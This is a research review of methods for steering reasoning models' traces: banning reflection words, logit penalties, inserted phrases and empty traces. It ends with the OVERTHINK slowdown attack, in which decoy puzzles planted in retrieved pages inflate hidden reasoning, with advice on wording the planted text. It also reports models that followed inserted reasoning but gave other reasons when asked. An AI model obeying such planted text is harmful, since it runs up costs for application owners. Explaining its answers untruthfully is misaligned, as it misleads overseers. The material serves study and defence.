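Models still re-check their work when these words are banned. On one AMC problem, the unaltered Qwen3-32B found the correct answer, 36, then derived essentially the same algebra five times by the researchers' count. Under the ban, it reached 36, wrote "Hold on, before finalizing answer" and checked both equations. It then wrote "BUT hold on" and began a passage labelled "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH", although "but" and "alternative" were both on the list of banned words. Either the vocabulary search missed the capitalised forms or the model spelled them from smaller tokens.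 The second approach also gave 36, so the ban did not remove all of the redundant checking.

Under the ban, QvQ-72B-Preview switched languages in the middle of English sentences in a trace about a video of a pendulum, writing "any" and "another" in Chinese and "other" in Spanish. The trace was 445 tokens long, compared with 2,119 without the ban, and Wang, Feng and colleagues present it as more concise and straightforward. But the model only described the video and then picked the correct option without giving a reason, whereas without the ban it had argued from the conservation of energy.

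Even without a ban, models can start a re-check with many different phrases. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, returned to points where a model had written "Wait" and sampled the continuation again. Some of the new continuations began "Let me double-check" or "Just to make sure I didn't make a mistake". A ban therefore removes the most common openings but leaves others available, so the model starts fewer re-checks. If errors also make the other openings more likely, useful re-checks should survive more often than redundant ones.

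### The mutual-information study

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, to study how much a model's activations at each token of its reasoning reveal about the correct answer. They recorded the last layer's activations at each token and compared them with the activations the same model produced when given the correct answer.

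Because mutual information is hard to compute for such long lists of numbers, they used a substitute called the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion:

$$\text{HSIC}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(K_X H K_Y H)$$

$K_X$ is a table of similarities between every pair of $n$ items in one set of activations, and $K_Y$ is the corresponding table for the other set. $H$ subtracts the averages, and the trace, tr, adds up the products of matching entries. The result is high when items that are alike in one set are also alike in the other.

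The values were mostly low and steady but peaked sharply at 0.5% to 4.8% of tokens, depending on the model. When the researchers converted the activations at these peaks into words, "So", "Hmm" and "Wait" were prominent in several models, but QwQ-32B's most frequent peak words included "To", "the" and "we".

Two theorems set a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a wrong answer. Both bounds fall as the activations of the whole trace contain more information about the correct answer. The upper bound is half the remaining uncertainty about the answer, measured in bits, and it holds for a model that makes the best use of its activations. The theorems add up the new information from each step, but the experiment measured each step separately, so a peak might only repeat information that was already present. The theorems also don't show whether a particular word is needed.

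Banning the words provides more direct evidence. Qian and colleagues set the probabilities of varying numbers of peak words to zero and tested the models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Accuracy fell significantly, while banning the same number of random other tokens had little or no effect. This control is weak because most tokens in a vocabulary of over 100,000 almost never occur in a mathematical trace, so banning a few at random changes very little. A fairer comparison would ban other words as common as "So".

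The decline was also uneven, and accuracy sometimes rose as the ban covered more words. Qian and colleagues attribute this to substitution, since a model that could not begin with "Wait" might write "But wait" instead.

### Why the results disagree

The two studies banned different words. With punctuation and single characters removed, Qian and colleagues' list of peak words includes "So", "Let", "First", "Then", "Since", "Therefore" and "If", all of which NoWait leaves available. These words introduce the steps of an ordinary argument, so banning them could make a model less accurate even if every re-check were useless.

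Liu, Shen and colleagues came closer to testing "Wait" alone. They studied self-affirmation reflections, re-checks that only confirm what the model has already written, and found that "Wait" tended to be less probable at the start of these than at the start of other re-checks. They therefore banned "Wait" and "wait" only where the word's probability was below a threshold. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC 2023, GSM8K and MATH-500, with the change in tokens in brackets. The first three models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

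| Model | Unaltered | Ban below 0.3 | Ban below 0.7 | Ban below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 64.9% | 65.2% (−7%) | 63.1% (−15%) | 64.2% (−19%) |
| R1-Distill 7B | 81.3% | 82.8% (−5%) | 82.0% (−14%) | 80.2% (−17%) |
| R1-Distill 32B | 88.2% | 89.0% (−1%) | 88.2% (−11%) | 87.2% (−12%) |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2% | 92.2% (−3%) | 92.1% (−9%) | 91.2% (−10%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.5% | 92.3% (−3%) | 92.9% (−6%) | 91.9% (−8%) |

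Even at a threshold of 0.9, which allows the word only when the model is almost certain to write it, average accuracy fell by at most about one point. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, NoWait lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 6.1 points and the 7B distilled model's by 8.2, while the narrow ban at the 0.9 threshold raised them by 0.3 and 0.1. The teams used different sampling settings, but those alone are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

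Adding words to the narrow ban increased the savings but lowered accuracy further. In the 1.5B model at the 0.9 threshold, adding "alternatively" and "but" raised the saving from 19% to 44% and lowered average accuracy from 64.2% to 62.4%.

The way developers train a model seems to matter too. Five of the six models whose activations Qian and colleagues measured had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whereas NoWait's main results on mathematics come from models trained with reinforcement learning. When Wang, Feng and colleagues compared the two kinds, the distilled models lost more on harder problems:

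| Model | Training | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Distilled | 96.3% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 73.3% | 78.0% → 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distilled | 97.5% → 94.5% | 77.3% → 72.7% | 74.6% → 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distilled | 93.8% → 95.5% | 70.0% → 65.3% | 70.0% → 56.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 73.0% → 72.0% | 34.7% → 26.7% | 40.0% → 31.3% |

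They suggest that distilled models copy the structure of their training traces and cannot easily reason without the words that structure relies on. This is plausible, because models mostly learn "wait" from such traces. But the comparison is poorly controlled. The reinforcement-trained model is also the largest, and some baselines look wrong. Without the ban, the 14B model beat the 32B one by 11 points on AIME 2025, and this high baseline accounts for much of the 14B model's apparent loss. The 7B model's 34.7% on AIME 2024 is also far below the 54.4% that Aghajohari and colleagues measured.

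Liu, Shen and colleagues' results are better evidence for the same pattern. At the 0.9 threshold, their three distilled models lost between 3.4 and 4.1 points on AIME 2024, while QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B each lost 1.6. Model size cannot explain the gap, because one of the distilled models also has 32 billion parameters. But each figure comes from only 240 attempts, so the gap could still be partly due to chance.

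Trace length probably affected which words Qian and colleagues chose in their mutual-information study. The traces they searched for peaks averaged between 490 and 512 tokens, which suggests a cap at 512. Full traces are usually far longer, so the peaks mostly come from the start of a trace, when a model is setting up the problem and has little to re-check. They also used greedy decoding, which often sends small distilled models into loops, so a small change to the text could change the score a lot.

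### A tight token limit and the "wait" cascade

A tight token limit can also make a ban look harmless. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a penalty to stop the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from producing eight reflection words and phrases, including "wait", "hmm", "but" and "okay". The average score across six mathematics tests was 43.9 without the penalty and 44.0 with it, and the penalty made responses 30.6% shorter.

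The limit was 8,192 tokens, and the unaltered model averaged 7,410 on AIME 2024, so many of its responses must have been cut off before they reached an answer. Under the penalty, the share of failures that the team blamed on excessive reflection and cut-off responses fell from 86% to 37%. The saved tokens therefore let more responses finish, which could have hidden worse reasoning. Scores fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points on four of the six tests and rose on the other two. With a higher token limit, the same penalty might have lowered the average score.

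The team also tested whether one "wait" leads to more by inserting the word once into 100 responses that did not contain it. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about 100-fold. Preventing the first "wait" may therefore prevent several later ones, so a ban could also help defend against attacks that multiply reflection words.

The size of this cascade depends on the starting probability, which was presumably very low in responses without the word. If the probability at each position rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the chance of another "wait" within 20 tokens is only about 2%, but if it rises from 0.1% to 10%, the chance is about 88%.

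Ding and colleagues then used the ban during training. For each question, the model wrote four responses normally and four without the reflection words. A modified version of GRPO gave extra credit to correct responses without the words, and penalised the words more heavily in wrong responses. After 80 training steps, the model could use the words freely again. Its average score was 47.9, and its responses were 15.4% shorter than the original model's. Ordinary GRPO reached 46.6 and shortened responses by 6.2%. This training saved about half as many tokens as the outright ban but gave better accuracy.

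### Penalising changes of approach

A reflection word can also interrupt useful work. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault called underthinking, in which a model abandons a promising approach too early. QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 changed approach far more often in wrong responses than in correct ones. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one approach that could have led to the right answer, according to two automated judges that were about 82% accurate when checked. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also associates premature switching with harder problems and wrong answers.

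Wang, Liu and colleagues' remedy is a thought-switching penalty, known as TIP. It lowers the logits of words such as "alternatively" near the start of each new approach:

$$\hat z_{t,v} = \begin{cases} z_{t,v} - \alpha & \text{if } v \text{ is a switching word and } t < \Psi + \beta \\ z_{t,v} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_{t,v}$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $t$, and $\Psi$ is the position where the current approach began. The team chose a penalty $\alpha$ of 3 and a window $\beta$ of 600 tokens. At their temperature of 0.7, the penalty cuts the odds of a switching word by a factor of about 73, so a word with a 50% chance of appearing drops to about 1.4%. The penalty stops applying after 600 tokens on one approach.

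They generated 32 responses to each problem:

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Switching words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH-500, hardest level | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA Diamond | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

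Accuracy rose every time, but it rose most where the number of switching words fell least. If switching too early were the main cause of the errors, we would expect accuracy to rise most where that number fell most. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to finish each idea before moving on barely reduced switching and lowered accuracy to 72.4%.

The benefits were smaller in later tests. Liu, Shen and colleagues applied the same penalty and window to "wait" alone in five models, and average accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.0 points. They then removed the window and penalised "wait" throughout the 1.5B model's traces. With a penalty of 10, accuracy was 64.7% and responses were 20% shorter, about the same as with their 0.9 threshold. In this model at least, banning "wait" only when its probability is low therefore has no clear advantage over penalising it everywhere.

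### Raising and lowering the odds in cycles

A penalty can only make reflection words less frequent. In *CyclicReflex*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted a 7B distilled model's MATH-500 answers into easy, medium and hard groups by length and number of reflection words. TIP improved accuracy on the hard group but reduced it on the other two. In one medium example, the unaltered model used 32 reflection words and found the right answer, while the penalised model used 11 and got it wrong. Their version of TIP applied the penalty only near the start of the trace, so this is not an exact test of the original.

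Their alternative adds a changing amount to the logits of reflection words:

$$\delta(t) = A\left|\,4\cdot\frac{(t - C/4) \bmod C}{C} - 2\,\right| - A$$

The adjustment $\delta(t)$ is a triangular wave with height $A$ and period $C$. With $A = 5$ and $C = 600$, it rises from 0 to +5 at token 150, falls to −5 at token 450 and returns to 0 at token 600, where the cycle restarts. This makes the model more likely to re-check or change course in one part of each cycle and to continue with its current approach in the other. Fan and colleagues borrowed the idea from neural network training schedules that alternate between large and small steps.

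They compared several ways of adjusting the words in the 7B model:

| Adjustment | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 43% | 31% | 81% |
| TIP | 87% | 43% | 30% | 85% |
| Same window as TIP, but raised | 85% | 40% | 33% | 83% |
| Random changes | 82% | 41% | 30% | 79% |
| Steady decline from raised to lowered | 87% | 45% | 33% | 87% |
| Cycles | 89% | 50% | 37% | 90% |

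The cycles did best on every test without making responses longer. But the seven-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to only about two problems. The researchers also searched for the best height and period separately on each dataset, which favours settings that happened to suit those problems.

Their set-up may also have left the model more room to improve than usual. They limited responses to 8,192 tokens and told the model to keep them short. The unaltered Qwen3-4B scored only 60% on MATH-500, whereas Brown and colleagues measured 93.9%. The cycles raised the 60% score to 68%. An operator with a higher limit and an ordinary prompt might see little or no gain.

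Another experiment by Fan and colleagues shows more clearly when re-checking is useful. They took 50 problems that the 7B model had answered wrongly, added some or all of the faulty trace to the prompt, and asked the model to try again. It recovered most often with the cycles and much less often with TIP. In one example, the faulty trace included the false claim that the digits of 17, 53, 71 and 97 each sum to 8. The unaltered model repeated the wrong answer, 4, but with the cycles it double-checked, excluded 97 and correctly answered 3.

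## Phrases written into the model's reasoning

Software that can append "Wait" to a trace can also insert a whole sentence, which can direct what the model reasons about instead of only prompting it to continue. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) introduced this method as thinking intervention. The operator's software inserts a phrase into the trace or replaces part of it, and the model continues from the altered text. For example, if a user asks for a travel itinerary without commas, the software can begin the trace with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

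### Start, middle or end

The software checks the last few tokens of the trace and inserts the phrase when a chosen trigger appears. To insert a phrase at the start, it uses the trace's opening marker as the trigger. In the middle of the trace, "wait" or "Hmm" can trigger a request to review the previous steps. The end marker can trigger a reminder of points the model may have missed.

The researchers found that phrases at the start of the reasoning worked better than phrases in the middle or near the end at making a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refuse harmful requests. They suggest that reasoning becomes harder to redirect once it has gone some way in the wrong direction.

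In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in the OLMo-3-7B base model's answers to MATH-500 problems. Accuracy was 38% without the word. It rose to about 70% when "Okay" opened the first or second paragraph, but fell to between 23% and 30% when it opened any of the next four.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a second model, the controller, to guide every step of the trace. For each step, the controller picks a strategy, such as planning, exploring or checking, and writes the opening words. The reasoning model then completes the step. To train the controller, the researchers had Qwen3-32B label the steps of 7,500 existing traces and extract each step's opening.

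### Why the model continues the phrase as its own

A language model has no separate record of which tokens it sampled and which ones the software inserted. It computes the next token from all the text so far, where both kinds look the same. Training makes different continuations likely after the trace than after the prompt, because the user's turn usually contains someone else's request, while the text after the trace's opening marker usually contains the model's own earlier steps.

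In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same hint, to leave Lincoln out of a list, in three places. When the hint was in the user's prompt, the model wrote that the user wanted it to exclude Lincoln. When it was in the system prompt, which normally holds the operator's instructions, the model referred to "the assistant's think section". The model wrote "I should avoid Lincoln" only when the hint was in its reasoning trace.

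Their main experiment used 50 requests for a list of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where one item almost always appears in the answer. The researchers began the model's reasoning with a sentence that rejected this item, giving a reason that was either openly hostile to humans or superficially plausible. They then asked the model why the item was missing.

| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, hostile reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Model admits hostile reason | Model admits plausible reason |
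|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models usually followed the inserted reasoning, but all except one seldom mentioned it when asked to explain their answers. They typically gave another reason, such as wanting a diverse range of fields. An operator therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to find out what an inserted phrase did.

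These results show that text in the reasoning trace affects the answer, but they do not show that it has more effect there than in the prompt. A model would presumably also leave Einstein off a list if the user asked it to.

The thinking-intervention researchers plotted the model's attention to see why a phrase might work better in the trace than in the prompt. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to computing the next one. Later reasoning drew mostly on earlier reasoning and very little on the prompt, and an inserted phrase received more attention than an instruction in the prompt. This could explain the difference, but high attention to a phrase does not prove that it changed the answer. The first-person wording seems to matter less than the location, since phrases that addressed the model as "you" worked about as well.

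### Gains over a reminder in the prompt

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* also compares reminders in the prompt with reminders in the reasoning trace, using IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with constraints that software can check. A second language model wrote each reminder by restating the prompt's constraints. The researchers either added the reminder to the prompt or put it in the first person at the start of the trace.

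Putting the phrase in the reasoning trace raised the share of responses that met every constraint by 5.7 percentage points over the original prompt in the 7B distilled model, 5.0 in the 14B, 6.7 in the 32B and 3.0 in QwQ-32B. In the 32B distilled model, however, the phrase did only 1.9 points better than a reminder in the prompt, so most of the gain came from restating the constraints and a smaller part from doing so inside the trace.

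Another test, SEP, gives the model a task and some data that contains an unrelated instruction, which the model should ignore. The inserted phrase told the model to follow the instructions in the task and none in the data. The table shows how often each model ignored the unrelated instruction:

| Model | Original prompt | Reminder in prompt | Phrase in trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
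| R1-Distill 14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

Used alone, the phrase in the trace worked better than the reminder in two models, equally well in one and worse in QwQ-32B. Using both worked best in every model and changed the quality of work on the main task by less than a point. Even with both, all four models followed the unrelated instruction in at least a third of cases. The 7B model probably started with a high score because it is less capable, and may fail to carry out the unrelated instruction even if it tries.

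### Safer refusals

The largest gains came on XSTest, a set of 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. With no extra instructions, the distilled models complied with nearly all the harmless requests but refused fewer than 20% of the harmful ones. Opening the trace with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by more than 40 percentage points at all three model sizes. Compliance with harmless requests fell by less than two percentage points in the 14B and 32B models, and by more in the 7B.

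The phrase also helped when the prompt already contained safety instructions. With a prompt that put safety ahead of other goals, the 32B model refused about 75% of harmful requests and complied with about 95% of harmless ones, rates similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. On SORRY-Bench, a broader set of unsafe requests, adding the phrase to a standard safety prompt raised refusals by nearly 20 points, to about 87%.

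These gains are so large partly because the distilled models refused so little to begin with. A longer and more detailed safety phrase led to more refusals of harmful requests, but also of harmless ones. Write access to the trace can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. Most providers do not offer such access, and the researchers advise providers to weigh this risk before offering it.

### Filling the trace in advance

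An inserted phrase can also replace the reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) introduced NoThinking, which fills the trace with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", closes it with the end marker and lets the model answer. *AdaptThink* simplifies NoThinking to an empty trace, in which the end marker is the first token. The model still writes out a solution in its answer, but mostly without the searching and backtracking of a normal trace.

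Ma and colleagues tested the 32B distilled model on seven sets of problems. On the two sets about formal theorem proving, NoThinking matched normal reasoning with 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other five, which cover competition mathematics and programming, NoThinking was less accurate when the model had one attempt per problem.

The gap narrowed with more attempts. If $c$ of $n$ sampled responses to a problem are correct, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them includes at least one correct response is

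$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If two out of ten responses are correct, for example, one attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and five attempts include a correct one 78% of the time. At the largest $k$ tested (16 to 64, depending on the problems), NoThinking caught up with normal reasoning on every set while using 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens. This helps in practice only if someone can recognise the correct response. Theorem proving suits the method because software can check every proof. On those problems, NoThinking with parallel attempts beat normal reasoning in about a seventh of the time.

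NoThinking also did well under tight token limits. With about 700 tokens, it solved 51.3% of AMC 2023 problems, compared with 28.9% for normal reasoning. Normal reasoning is rarely finished by then, so the software has to force an answer from an incomplete trace, while NoThinking uses all its tokens on the solution. At around 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning was again more accurate on a single attempt.

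Developers can use the same shortcut in training. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* describes a stage of reinforcement learning in which the software closes the reasoning trace immediately. The trained models became more accurate and used fewer tokens, even when they later reasoned normally.

### "Okay" as a switch

A single word can bring back much of the reasoning that an empty trace removes. Many reasoning models begin their traces with "Okay". In Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Think*, the researchers measured which opening tokens received the most attention as Qwen3-8B wrote its response. In normal reasoning it was "Okay", and after an empty trace it was the line breaks that follow the end marker. They then tried different openings:

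| Opening | MATH-500 | AIME 2022–2024 | GPQA | Uses of "wait" on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trace, starting with "Okay" | 94.6% | 71.6% | 60.9% | 81,367 |
| Line breaks and "Okay", no markers | 94.1% | 72.7% | 59.3% | 80,272 |
| Empty trace | 83.2% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 2,082 |
| Empty trace, then "Okay" | 92.3% | 55.3% | 47.3% | 33,724 |

"Okay" started full reasoning even without the opening marker, but only partly restored it after an empty trace. Yang and colleagues conclude that "Okay" switches reasoning on and that the line breaks after the end marker suppress it. The evidence for "Okay" is strong, but the evidence for the line breaks comes mainly from the model's attention. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the line breaks from that of the end marker, and line breaks without the marker did not suppress reasoning.

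Mid-Think combines the two signals to get reasoning of medium length. The software closes an empty trace, adds the line breaks and a substitute opening tag, and then writes "Okay". The results for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500 were:

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Empty trace | 86.3% | 899 |
| Mid-Think | 92.1% | 2,589 |
| Cap of 2,000 reasoning tokens | 89.6% | 2,673 |
| Request for brevity in the prompt | 91.2% | 3,131 |
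| Cap of 5,000 reasoning tokens | 92.2% | 4,136 |
| Normal reasoning | 94.4% | 4,904 |

Mid-Think was as accurate as the 5,000-token cap with 37% fewer tokens. It lost more accuracy in other tests. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 49.7% with Mid-Think and 65.9% with normal reasoning, though Mid-Think used less than a quarter of the tokens. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 12 to 13 points on MATH-500. Mid-Think also has only one intermediate setting, so an operator can't choose a particular reasoning length.

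The opening word has to match the model's training. Replacing "Okay" with "We" in Qwen3-8B lowered Mid-Think's accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.3% to 82.2%, slightly below the accuracy with an empty trace. But in DASD-4B-Thinking, whose traces normally begin "We need", "We" raised accuracy from 82.4% with an empty trace to 88.8%.

Yang and colleagues also used Mid-Think during reinforcement learning, which cut Qwen3-8B's training time from 54 hours to 46. They report that the model then scored 72.4% on AIME in normal use, compared with 69.8% after standard training. But it had scored 71.6% before either kind of training, so training with Mid-Think improved its accuracy by less than a point.

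### Learned cues, meaning and added length

An opening such as "Okay" gives the model no information about the problem. It works because of what followed it in training, regardless of its ordinary meaning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested this by editing the data for OLMo-3's mid-training, in which "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and repeated this stage of training. When they then started the model's answers with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample. In another version, they also paired "Okay" with questions instead of reasoning, and accuracy with "Okay" fell to 0.2%.

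Added length does not explain the effect either. In the released OLMo-3 base model, opening with "Okay" lengthened the average response from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but it also raised accuracy when the researchers cut responses to the same length, for lengths of 1,000 tokens or more. Some other openings produced responses about twice as long and lowered accuracy.

To test whether a whole sentence works through its meaning, researchers need a control sentence of the same length with a different meaning. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on how models interpret "some" and "or". A listener who hears "Some teenagers criticize Guy" usually infers that not all of them do, though the sentence would still be true if they all did. Similarly, "or" often suggests "not both". Reasoning led 30 of the 40 open models tested to interpret at least one of these words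 more literally.

The researchers opened the trace with one of three sentences, each 26 tokens long. The intent sentence was about what the speaker meant to convey, the neutral one called for careful step-by-step reasoning, and the logic one called for checking what the words strictly entail. An earlier neutral sentence had only 16 tokens, so the researchers reported those results separately. The table shows how often the models chose the everyday reading, "not all" or "not both":

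| Condition | "Some", Qwen3-8B | "Or", Qwen3-8B | "Some", Qwen3-32B | "Or", Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 29.5% | 37.4% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| Normal reasoning | 0.0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 8.1% |
| Neutral sentence | 2.6% | 1.0% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Logic sentence | 9.0% | 4.0% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Intent sentence | 12.8% | 15.2% | 29.5% | 26.3% |

The intent sentence restored the everyday reading most often in every column. All three sentences add 26 tokens, so length cannot explain its lead. The newer Qwen3.5-9B showed a larger difference on "some", with 44.9% for the intent sentence, 11.5% for the neutral one and 5.1% for the logic one.

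The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-8B on "some", where the intent sentence led the logic sentence by only 3.8 points, less than the variation between runs. Each word had only 26 to 33 test items. In both Qwen3 models, the intent sentence also recovered less than half of what reasoning had removed, short of the target the researchers had set in advance.

Qwen3-8B also became less accurate on a test of indirect answers, such as replying "I wore gloves" to a question about leaving fingerprints. Its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 78.2% with the intent sentence, and by about as much with the neutral and logic control sentences. Inserting any sentence at all therefore probably caused the drop, rather than thinking about the speaker's intent.

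Even when the sentences are matched, the reasoning after them may still differ in length. When Kou, Yang and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's normal traces at different points, the rate of the everyday "not all" reading rose from 35.8% with no reasoning to 52.0% after 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1% by the end. A sentence could therefore restore that reading just by shortening the reasoning.

Answering early raised accuracy more than adding an instruction to the prompt. On a related set of "some" and "or" questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 1.2% with normal reasoning, 3.5% when the prompt included an instruction suited to the task, and 20.5% when the researchers took the answer after the first 128 tokens of the trace.

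## Attacks that give the model more to reason about

An attacker who controls only the text a model reads can lead the model to write words like "Wait" in its reasoning trace, where an operator could insert them directly. The attacker does this by supplying material such as a puzzle with many steps or a set of contradictory claims. While the model works through this material, it keeps finding reasons to check and start again, and it remains unlikely to write the marker that ends its reasoning.

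### A decoy problem in a retrieved document

Chatbots and coding agents often fetch web pages, emails or code that strangers can edit. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) showed how to use such material for a slowdown attack, and they greatly expanded their tests in 2026. The attacker adds a decoy problem, unrelated to anything the user wants, to a page that the application is likely to retrieve. When the user asks an ordinary question, the model solves the decoy in its hidden trace and then answers as usual. The user, who often pays a flat fee or nothing, notices only a delay, while the application's owner pays for every extra token.

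The attacker needs no weights or logits. Being able to query the target model is enough, and a similar model will do if the target is out of reach. The attacker's goal is to find the altered document $z^*$ that costs the most reasoning without changing the answer:

$$z^* = \arg\max_{\tilde z}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(q,\tilde z)\ \middle|\ \tilde a \approx a\right]$$

Here $R(q,\tilde z)$ is the number of reasoning tokens the model writes for question $q$ when it reads document $\tilde z$, $\tilde a$ is the resulting answer, and $a$ is the answer it would have given with the original document. The formula uses an expected value because trace length varies between runs. Most attacks on language models try to make the model produce something harmful or wrong, but this one includes a condition on the answer because a wrong answer would only alert the user.

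### Why a Sudoku costs more than an olympiad problem

A decoy problem's difficulty for people poorly predicts how many reasoning tokens a model will use on it. Kumar and colleagues gave several kinds of problem to three reasoning models and counted the reasoning tokens each model used. The Markov decision process in the second row is a small planning problem in which the solver calculates the expected reward from each of a few states. ARC consists of visual pattern puzzles, and IMO 2024 is that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

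| Decoy | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20,588 | 25,561 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process | 13,331 | 14,400 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
| ARC | 14,170 | 9,978 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
| IMO 2024 | 6,259 | 7,916 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench (trick questions) | 1,645 | 800 | 3,646 | 2,030 |
| Quantum physics | 550 | 883 | 2,959 | 1,464 |

Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest about problems whose steps they can check. Every number in a Sudoku must fit its row, column and box, so a model soon discovers a bad guess, goes back and tries another. In an olympiad proof, the model may have no easy way to tell whether a step is sound, which would give it less reason to backtrack. This fits the finding by Kou and colleagues that a planted arithmetic error makes "Wait" more likely.

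The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and a simpler explanation also fits the table. A Sudoku needs dozens of separate entries even when the solver makes no mistakes, so some of the length comes from writing them out. Counting the tokens that followed a re-check would help separate the two explanations. The ranking also varies by model, since DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens on the olympiad problems than on the ARC puzzles.

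### Keeping the answer correct

An attack that plants a puzzle in a web page fails if the model ignores the puzzle, or solves it and reports the solution to a confused user. Kumar and colleagues found that models tended to skip the puzzle when the planted text told them to solve it but keep the result out of the answer. The text worked better when it gave a plausible reason for solving the puzzle and let the result affect the answer only in some trivial way. In one failed attempt, the model wrote that the calculations had nothing to do with the murder mystery it was reading and that the request might be an attempt to make it do something unusual. It then answered from the story alone.

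The team scored each answer 1 if it contained only material relevant to the user's question, 0.5 if it mixed in some of the decoy, and 0 if it was all about the decoy. In the largest test, with nine models, the average score never fell below 93%.

That test used one generic decoy for every document. It covered FreshQA, whose factual questions come with long Wikipedia pages, SQuAD, whose questions come with a short passage, and three kinds of story problem from MuSR. OpenAI's o1 gave these results:

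| Test | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Amplification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 91% → 95% |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 100% → 100% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 | 74% → 72% |
| MuSR, locating objects | 720 | 7,320 | 10 | 34% → 30% |
| MuSR, assigning people to tasks | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 | 56% → 64% |

The figures of 13 for FreshQA and 46 for SQuAD are the highest among the nine models. The highest for MuSR, 12, comes from o4-mini on the object problems, where its accuracy fell from 54% to 46%.

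The attacked model wrote roughly the same number of tokens on every test. If a question normally takes $B$ tokens and the decoy adds $D$, amplification is

$$A = \frac{B+D}{B} = 1 + \frac{D}{B}$$

When $D$ is 7,000, $A$ is about 45 if $B$ is 160 and about 6 if $B$ is 1,300. The attack on SQuAD therefore cost the victim hardly more than the attack on the murder mysteries, although its amplification was more than seven times as high. For an application's owner, the number of tokens added per request is more useful than the amplification.

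Some models took up the decoy less readily. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew 20-fold on SQuAD but at most twofold on the MuSR stories, where it presumably left most of the decoys unsolved.

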